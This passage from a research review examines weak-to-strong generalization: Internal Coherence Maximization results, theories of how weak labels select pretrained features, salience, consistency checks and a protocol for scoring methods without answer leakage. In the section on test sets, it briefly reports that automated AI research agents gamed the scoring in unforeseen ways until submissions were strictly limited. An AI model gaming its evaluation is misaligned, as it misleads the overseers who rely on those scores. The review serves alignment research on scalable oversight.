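1. **Start with a few guesses.** It gives random labels to a small number of examples, typically eight.
2. **Label another example.** It picks an example, which may already have a label, and chooses the label the model considers most likely given the others.
3. **Repair contradictions.** If the new label conflicts with an old one, it tries the consistent combinations and keeps the one with the highest score.
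4. **Accept or reject the change.** It keeps any change that raises the score. It keeps a change that lowers the score with probability e^(Δ/T), where Δ is the change in score and T is a number that shrinks during the search. Harmful changes therefore become less likely to survive.
5. **Train the model.** Once the labels are complete, the researchers fine-tune the model on them.

Under the rules about contradictions, two different answers to a mathematics problem cannot both be correct, and if reply A is better than reply B, then B cannot be better than A. These rules prevent the search from giving every example the same label, which would make the labels perfectly predictable but useless. Without the rules, the search almost always did this on Alpaca, a dataset of paired replies to user requests, but rarely on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

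The table gives accuracies in percent for Llama 3 models. The consistency probe is an earlier unsupervised method that uses only logical consistency. The last column shows accuracy after fine-tuning on ground-truth labels, except for Alpaca, where the labels came from individual annotators.

| Task | Prompt without examples | Consistency probe | ICM | Fine-tuning on given labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
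| Checking GSM8K solutions | 48 | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca preferences | 50 | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
| Author's gender | – | – | 79.7 | 80.5 |

ICM came within about a point of fine-tuning on ground truth on all three tasks where the two can be compared. On Alpaca it did better than fine-tuning on human labels, but each training label came from one person, while each test answer was the majority vote of four. The model's labels were therefore better than a single annotator's for predicting a group's judgement. There is no figure for training on majority votes, so it is unclear how far ICM was from the ceiling on Alpaca.

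Wen and colleagues suspected that correct labels had leaked into their experiments, because the results seemed too good. They repeated the work with the labels removed from the file, and one of them replicated it independently on another model with different code. They could not check whether Llama's pretraining data included the test material. They argue that near-chance accuracy with a plain prompt makes this less worrying, but a model can be trained on an answer and still not produce it when prompted.

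ICM's labeling errors did less harm than random errors. When the researchers randomly corrupted correct labels to match ICM's accuracy, prompts with the corrupted labels gave substantially worse results. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, random errors had been the least harmful kind. The difference makes sense if ICM's errors mostly fall on examples that the model would get wrong anyway. Random errors also have less chance to average out in a prompt, which holds far fewer examples than a fine-tuning dataset.

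### A task that people do badly

Predicting an author's gender is the closest of these tasks to supervising a superhuman model. The model sees two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and picks the one more likely to be the man's. Wen and colleagues chose the task because pretrained models are much better at it than people, not because the prediction is useful. Five annotators, all native speakers with extensive reading and writing experience, were right about 60% of the time on 100 test pairs and 53.8% of the time on the 48 pairs they labelled for use in prompts.

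ICM reached about 80%, the same as training on correct labels, and prompts with the human labels did much worse. The test had only 100 pairs, so the human score could be off by about 10 points in either direction, but that is too little to explain the difference. If the annotators count as the weak supervisor, the model's PGR is (79.7 − 60) ÷ (80.5 − 60), or 0.96. The model used none of their labels, so some recovered performance may not require a supervisor.

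People cannot do this task well, so the model is unlikely to have learned it by imitating them. But it may have learned it from the many blogs whose writers state their gender. That would be pretraining leakage, because the model would have seen correct answers.

### A preference the model could not guess

Wen and colleagues also built a task that they expected ICM to fail. They imagined a person who especially likes poems about the sun. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun, and that poem was always the correct answer. Llama 70B was told only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing.

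The model could detect the word "sun", so it had the ability this task requires, but it lacked the information that the sun was what mattered. Its own criteria for a good poem have nothing to do with the sun, so labels based on them could be coherent and still miss what the person wanted.

Even a poor supervisor could have supplied that information. Suppose a supervisor labels 400 pairs of poems and makes random errors on 40% of them. The rule "prefer the poem with the sun" would match about 240 labels, while an unrelated rule would match about 200. That difference is four standard deviations, which is strong evidence for the sun rule if the student considers it at all. For this kind of task, the supervisor is useful because it identifies the goal, which it can do with labels far too inaccurate to teach a skill.

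ICM's successes also depended on some human direction. In every task, people wrote the statement the model had to judge, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and the model already understood those words roughly as intended. ICM failed on the sun task, where the description left out the criterion that determined the correct labels. Wen and colleagues say people would still have to write the principles a model should follow and check how it interprets them.

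### How weak labels select a feature

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) gives a theoretical account of how flawed labels can draw out something learned in pretraining. It considers a task with an easy part and a hard part, such as conversation in an unfamiliar language. Vocabulary and grammar are easy to learn but specific to that language, while logical reasoning is hard to learn but useful in many tasks. In the paper's mathematical model, each part depends on one direction in the input. The easy part trends upward or downward overall along its direction, which a single training step can detect, while the hard part has no such trend.

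The teacher starts from random weights and takes one training step on correct labels, which teaches it the easy direction but not the hard one. The student already has the hard direction from pretraining. One step on the teacher's labels teaches it what is specific to the task, so it then has both directions. If the student trains on these labels for too long, it can forget the hard direction, because the labels do not reinforce it.

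Moniri and Hassani also study a linear student that has learned one direction in pretraining. The correlation between that direction and the correct one is ζ, and

student error − teacher error = Δ − ζ² × B

Δ is what the difference would be without any help from pretraining, and B is the benefit of having learned exactly the right direction. If the teacher has trained as well as it can, Δ is never negative, so the student needs a large enough ζ to do better than the teacher. With Δ = 0.1 and B = 0.3, ζ has to exceed about 0.58. Because ζ is squared, a correlation of 0.5 with the right direction brings only a quarter of the benefit.

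In this model, a student can also beat its teacher without any relevant pretraining. If the teacher has overfitted to noise in its training data, a student with heavier regularisation can smooth some of it away. Outperforming the teacher therefore doesn't prove that training elicited knowledge the student already had.

Yao and colleagues add conditions on pretraining. In their simulation, a student without pretraining starts with a direction almost uncorrelated with the correct one (a correlation of about 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions) and cannot learn the task even from correct labels. This result is partly by design, because they chose a task too hard to learn from scratch. For pretraining to help, the concept must stand out from the noise in the data and match the task. When the concept was too faint, the student stayed at the level of a random start, however good the match. When the match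 was poor, even a good supervisor could not make up for it.

Given suitable pretraining, the weak labels in this model first determine whether the student should follow the pretrained direction or its opposite. This yes-or-no choice is much like the one in the consistency probe that Anthropic's agents developed. The labels then guide further training, which fails if the labels are too biased or the training steps are too large.

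*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) assumes the strong model has vaguer prior knowledge, which identifies the region of its representation that a task belongs to but not the exact direction within it. The strong model generates inputs that mostly fall in that region, the weak model scores them, and the strong model trains on a transformed version of the scores. The number of examples it needs grows roughly with s^1.5, where s is the number of dimensions in the region, and barely depends on the size of the whole space. In a simulation with a region of 128 dimensions out of 1,024, the neurons that started close enough to the right direction reached an alignment with it of about 0.95 (where 1 is perfect) in 10,000 steps.

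The proof requires both the weak model's error and the share of inputs from outside the region to be at most around 1/√s, which is about 0.09 for 128 dimensions. The larger of the two also limits how precisely the student can find the direction. In this theory, the student surpasses its teacher by keeping abilities that the specialised teacher never had. The proof does not show that the student becomes more accurate than the teacher on the target task. The theory explains how weak labels can select a feature, but not how a student corrects its teacher's mistakes about that feature.

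### Salience and the reward-modelling gap

Salience could explain why naive fine-tuning recovered so much more on language tasks than in reward modelling. A model could easily learn from ordinary text to tell whether a review is favourable. It is less obvious which of two replies a ChatGPT labeller preferred, and the answer may depend partly on instructions to labellers that the model never saw. A model trained on correct labels can learn such preferences from the labels, while a student with weak labels has to rely more on what it already represents. Low salience would therefore leave the student further behind the model trained on correct labels, which would lower PGR.

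Some evidence fits this account. Generative fine-tuning, which aims to increase salience, raised PGR in reward modelling. Awano and Suzuki suggest it worked by focusing the strong model on inputs relevant to the task. The early failures Yao and colleagues found on preference data also fit, since the concept may take time to form in pretraining.

Wen and colleagues' results suggest that preferences are only partly salient. For longer examples, they used a version of ICM that splits the data into parts and repeatedly relabels each part with a model trained on the others. They used 5,000 unlabelled pairs of replies to train reward models based on Claude 3.5 Haiku and the more capable Claude Sonnet 4. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a test for reward models, was 0.69 for Haiku and 0.79 for Sonnet. Both did better than the same models trained on 512 human labels.

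Haiku still did slightly better with ICM than with 5,000 human labels, but Sonnet now did better with the human labels. The difference came largely from two difficult test sets, one on chat and one on mathematics, where Sonnet with human labels reached 0.66 and most of the reward models were close to chance. The labels apparently supplied something that the model's own judgement did not.

Wen and colleagues then used the two kinds of reward model to train assistants based on Sonnet. A reward model for Claude Opus 4 gave both assistants about the same average score. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. If the model could label preferences this well by itself, a complete lack of the concept probably doesn't explain why one of the automated researchers' methods failed to improve Sonnet 4 in a later test, although the datasets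 may have differed.

Other evidence fits the salience account less well. Larger models should have clearer concepts of both human preferences and good chess, yet PGR hardly rose with student size in reward modelling and fell in chess. Burns and colleagues ran their probe and prompting experiments only on language tasks, so they did not measure whether preferences were less salient in the same models. They listed the difference between the two kinds of task and the definition of salience as open questions.

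### Measuring salience before training

Salience can explain why recovery differs only if it can be measured without looking at recovery. Otherwise, any low PGR can be blamed on a concept that was not salient enough. When one of the automated researchers' methods failed on code, its developers attributed the failure to the student's poor initial answers, which shows how easily such an explanation can be given once the result is known.

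ICM shows that the simplest measure, a model's accuracy with a plain prompt, can be badly misleading. Llama 8B was right on 48% of GSM8K solutions when prompted without examples, no better than chance, and on 77% after training on its own labels. A low score may only mean that the prompt did not make the task clear.

Linear probes predict student accuracy better. Yao and colleagues trained probes on saved versions of Pythia and OLMo from the first part of pretraining, then compared the probes' accuracy with that of students trained from the same versions. The table shows R², the share of the variation in student accuracy explained by a straight-line fit. It also includes the model's evaluation loss, a general measure of how well the model predicts text, for comparison.

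| Model and preference data | Linear probe | Evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |

The probe was the better predictor in three of the four cases, and Yao and colleagues suggest using it to estimate whether weak-to-strong training will work before doing the full run. But part of the correlation may result from the experimental design. In their main description of the experiments, the student trains only a linear layer on top of a frozen model. That would make the student itself a kind of linear probe, trained on weak labels instead of correct ones.

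These results compare versions of one model on one task, so they do not show whether a probe could predict that the same model will recover half of the gap on one task and a tenth on another. Researchers could test this by probing a single model on many tasks, including chess and reward modelling, and predicting the PGR for each before training the students. None of these studies did that, so for now salience explains the difference between language tasks and reward modelling only after the fact.

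Probes also need correct labels, which would not be available for tasks that people cannot judge. ICM's score does not need labels, but it can only show that the model has found some coherent concept. In the poem task, that concept might be good rhythm or vivid imagery rather than the sun, so a high score would not show that the model knows the task.

Weak labels could help check whether the model has found the intended concept. Suppose people are right on 60% of pairs, the model's own labels are right on 80%, and their errors are unrelated. The two sets would agree on 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of pairs, compared with about 50% if the model had picked an unrelated concept. With 100 pairs, the difference could easily be due to chance, but with 1,000 it would be nearly four standard deviations. Even then, a concept that merely overlaps with the intended one could produce the same agreement.

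## Whether recovery can be achieved and checked without the right answers

People supervising a model more capable than themselves would lack the right answers both when training it and when checking whether the training worked. Experimenters have the answers, and even if they keep them out of the training labels, they can use them to pick a method, tune its settings and decide when to stop training. A high PGR obtained this way is weaker evidence against a real ceiling on recovery, because the answers may have supplied information that the weak labels lacked.

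### What the answers add

The clearest measurements concern when to stop training. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues gained 15 points of PGR by stopping students at their peak accuracy, but they needed the correct answers to find that peak. Stopping by agreement with held-out weak labels, which doesn't require the correct answers, gained only about 5 of those points. In reward modelling with generative fine-tuning, the PGR of 30–40% also depended on stopping at the peak, which added about 5 points.

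*From Linear to Nonlinear* shows that whether a student beats its teacher can depend on when training stops. It proves that, with plentiful data, a simple image network can beat its teacher if training stops early, but the proof does not cover a student that trains until it stops changing. In its experiments, accuracy often fell after the early phase and levelled off near the teacher's accuracy or below it. Developers without the right answers could not measure this accuracy, so they would have to find a good stopping point some other way.

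Burns and colleagues also needed the right answers to balance their data. They made right and wrong examples about equally common in every language dataset, sometimes by dropping examples from the larger group. The confidence loss relies on this balance to set its threshold. For unbalanced tasks, they suggest estimating the proportion from the weak labels, but a teacher that labels too many examples as right would distort the estimate. Some related losses they tried gave poor results on very unbalanced data.

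The researchers also disclose that they compared students with the ground truth many times while developing their methods. They tried about ten other approaches, including stronger regularisation, rephrased questions and averaging the model's weights over training, and most gave no consistent improvement. Picking the best of many methods by test score favours those that happen to suit the test. To guard against this, the researchers kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of development, but the median PGR of nearly 80% with the confidence loss still includes tasks they had used in development.

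### When the test set becomes a validation set

Machine learning normally uses separate data for choosing a model and for judging it. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, recommends using a validation set to decide when to stop training and a separate test set to estimate the final error. Using the same data for both can make the estimate too optimistic.

The agents in the study of automated researchers could make unlimited submissions, so Wen and colleagues say the test set behind the PGR of 0.97 was in effect a validation set. The agents also gamed the scoring in ways the team had not predicted, so the team recommends testing such methods on entirely new datasets.

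Choosing the best of many methods by test score can inflate the measured PGR, even if all the methods are equally good. Suppose the teacher scores 75%, the ceiling is 85%, and 100 different methods all have a true accuracy of 80%, for a PGR of 0.5. On a test of 1,000 questions, each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 100 methods would score about 3.2 points too high on average, for a measured PGR of 0.82. Real methods often answer the same questions in the same way, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller. But a search that builds each method on the previous winner can also pick up real quirks of the dataset, which this calculation leaves out.

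Selection probably doesn't explain most of the 0.97, given the later 0.94 on mathematics. But if Wen and colleagues chose the method's settings for mathematics by test score, the 0.94 is slightly too high as well.

### Checking on tasks that people can judge

EleutherAI argues that a trusted validation set is necessary because success on one task or model size poorly predicts success on another. Even if a model generalizes as its developers hoped, they have to verify this with a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision. EleutherAI does not say where that signal would come from.

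One option is for developers to choose the method that works best on easier tasks that people can judge, then trust it on harder ones. But the improvement may not carry over. When Burns and colleagues trained chess models only on easy puzzles, the improvement often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher, but not to the hardest ones. Supervisors who could check puzzles only up to 1500 would have concluded that the training worked.

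Burns and colleagues also defined the difficulty of a language question by the smallest model that could answer it reliably. They then trained models on equal numbers of correctly labelled questions, varying only the maximum difficulty. Accuracy generally rose when harder questions were included, so easy examples did not fully substitute for hard ones, even with correct labels. But large models often did well when trained on easy examples alone, which is more encouraging for supervising advanced systems.

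A stress test gave similarly mixed results. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. The probe was useful on Llama 3.1 70B, with an AUC of 0.87, but fairly poor on the 8-billion-parameter version, with an AUC of 0.67. On the smaller model, a probe trained without labels on a balanced set of commands had reached 0.75.

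These experiments test whether training on easy tasks carries over to hard ones, which differs slightly from using easy tasks to choose a method. Choosing a method this way works as long as the best method on easy tasks is also the best on hard ones, even if its accuracy differs between the two. Researchers could test this directly by ranking many weak-to-strong methods on easy questions and comparing the ranking with one from hard questions.

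### Checking whether answers are consistent

Burns and colleagues suggested that the intended behaviour should have properties that people can measure without the right answers. For example, it should be consistent, and eliciting it should not require changing the model much. EleutherAI points out a weakness of relying on what comes naturally to a model. A student that keeps retraining on its own labels may settle on whatever rule is most salient to it, even if that rule has nothing to do with the task.

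Consistency predicts accuracy to some extent. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 several versions of each financial question, for example with the options reordered or the text paraphrased or translated. They scored the consistency of each set of answers from 0 to 1. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Consistency score | Share of all cases | Correct |
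|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or higher | 90% | 94% |
| Below 0.8 | 10% | 66% |

Inconsistent answers were much more likely to be wrong, but the consistent group was so large that it still contained 60% of all the errors. Keeping only the consistent answers would reduce the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. In 78% of the consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question, so asking it again would not have helped. Asking the other model would have been of limited help because the two tended to be wrong on the same cases. Both were wrong in 282 of 4,264 shared cases, compared with about 45 if their errors had been unrelated.

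The consistency probe from the automated study checks whether a model still prefers the same reply after two replies swap places. When Zhang and colleagues reordered the options in their questions, every consistent error was the same wrong answer in all the orders they tried. A student with a firm misconception would pass this kind of check. All their questions were about finance, and the models answered more than 90% correctly, so the proportions could be quite different for a student learning from weak labels.

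Consistent answers can also reflect a concept other than the intended one. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) found seven language models whose responses depended reliably on the input, but a simple measure of text similarity did better than most of them on the intended quality. Canavan and colleagues tested statements from a fact-checking site. When the prompt asked whether a statement was true, labels from almost every method matched the statement's political leaning more closely than its accuracy. In another test, they added a character to the prompt who agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. The character was no more likely to agree with the right solution than the wrong one, but most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy.

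Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or the usual weak-to-strong methods, so their results do not show how often a weakly supervised student would make these mistakes. Weak labels might help, since even inaccurate ones could indicate that the task is about facts and not politics. But Canavan and colleagues used correct answers to choose which end of an unsupervised probe meant "true" and which layer of the model to read. Developers without any answers would probably do somewhat worse, and they might not notice, because a method that passes the standard benchmarks can fail on a real task without visible signs.

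### Predicting recovery from the models' features

Consistency checks look at answers, but a developer could also compare what the teacher and student are able to learn. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives a measure from the models' internal representations of unlabelled examples:

M = ‖P_s (I − P_w)‖

P_w and P_s describe the patterns of labels that the weak teacher and the strong student can learn from their most reliable features. Applying I − P_w to a pattern of labels leaves the part the teacher misses, and then applying P_s keeps only what the student could have learned. M is the largest effect these two steps can have on any pattern of labels. When M is large, the teacher may make mistakes that the student can reproduce. In the mathematical model, the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the ceiling model's is at most about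 C × M², where C depends on how much the correct labels vary. Halving M therefore cuts this limit by three quarters.

The measure correlated strongly with student performance when the teachers were 150 small transformers on molecular tasks and 22 text-embedding models on language tasks. The correlation was also strong when 28 language models supervised Qwen-7B and the researchers fine-tuned the whole student, a case the theory does not cover.

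This is promising for choosing a teacher without labels. But each experiment kept the student fixed and varied the teacher, so the results don't yet show whether the measure can identify the best training method or stopping point for a given teacher and student. A correlation across teachers also doesn't guarantee that any particular student is accurate enough to use.

The theory also shows that a student can fit its teacher's weak labels closely in training without repeating all of the teacher's mistakes on new data. In one example, the student fits the labels almost perfectly, but its error on new data is 0.16, while the teacher's is 0.40. It has memorised part of the teacher's error using features that have almost no effect on new examples.

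### People with AI assistance

People could also check a sample of answers slowly, with tools and help from other models. The evidence for this is indirect because it concerns AI judges working alone. In a study by Krumdick and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions and experts marked 1,200 model responses. Without a reference answer, AI judges agreed with the experts mainly on questions the judges could answer correctly themselves. Help from such a judge would be least useful on questions too hard for both the person and the judge.

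Researchers already use some AI assistance to establish the ground truth. Wen and colleagues, in their work on unsupervised elicitation, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check the intermediate steps of mathematics solutions against worked solutions from the dataset. Supervisors of a superhuman model would have no worked solutions for an assistant to check against.

Experts could still establish a few answers at great expense. If they determined the answers to 200 questions and a student got 80% right, its true accuracy would probably be within about 5.5 percentage points of 80%. This is precise enough to reveal a serious failure, but usually not to choose between two good methods. Zhang and colleagues recommend using a small labelled sample to find out how many errors a consistency filter lets through before anyone relies on it. The sample becomes less useful as an independent check each time developers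 change a method in response to it.

### A protocol for separating a better method from a lucky one

Existing benchmarks have correct answers, so researchers can test whether a method would have worked without those answers. A suitable experiment would use the original study's held-out models and tasks along with the new datasets that Wen and colleagues recommend.

1. **Develop on one group of tasks.** Researchers may use the correct answers here as often as they like, to compare methods and choose settings.
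2. **Fix the whole procedure.** They write down the loss, the settings, the number of runs and a stopping rule that uses only weak labels or the student's own outputs.
3. **Train on new tasks.** They apply the procedure without changes. Some of these tasks should be harder, have unbalanced answers, or contain a misleading feature that is easy to notice.
4. **Predict the result.** Before seeing any scores, they use consistency or another label-free check to estimate how accurate each student is.
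5. **Score once.** Someone outside the team holds the answers and reports the average over all runs, along with naive fine-tuning and a ceiling model that had equally careful training.

The experimenters should also score the method on fresh questions from the development tasks. Suppose PGR is 0.90 on the original development questions, 0.75 on fresh questions from the same tasks and 0.40 on the new tasks. The drop from 0.90 to 0.75 comes from selecting the method on the original questions, and the drop from 0.75 to 0.40 comes from poor transfer to other tasks. Without the score on fresh questions, the experimenters couldn't tell how much of the total drop came from each cause.

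The final test needs many questions. With a gap of 10 points and 1,000 questions, chance moves a student's PGR by about 0.13, so a difference of 0.1 between methods could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 questions, chance moves it by about 0.04. Limiting the number of submissions is a weaker safeguard than scoring only once. Wen and colleagues found that a limit stopped their agents from gaming the scores only when it was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

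Afterwards, the outside scorer could release the answers, and the researchers could repeat the training, using the answers to choose the best stopping point and settings. The difference between the two PGRs would measure how much having the answers improved recovery on those tasks. If the first PGR were high and the difference small, that would be strong evidence against a ceiling on tasks of that kind. The predictions from the fourth step matter more for tasks where no one has the answers, because supervisors would have only such checks to rely on.
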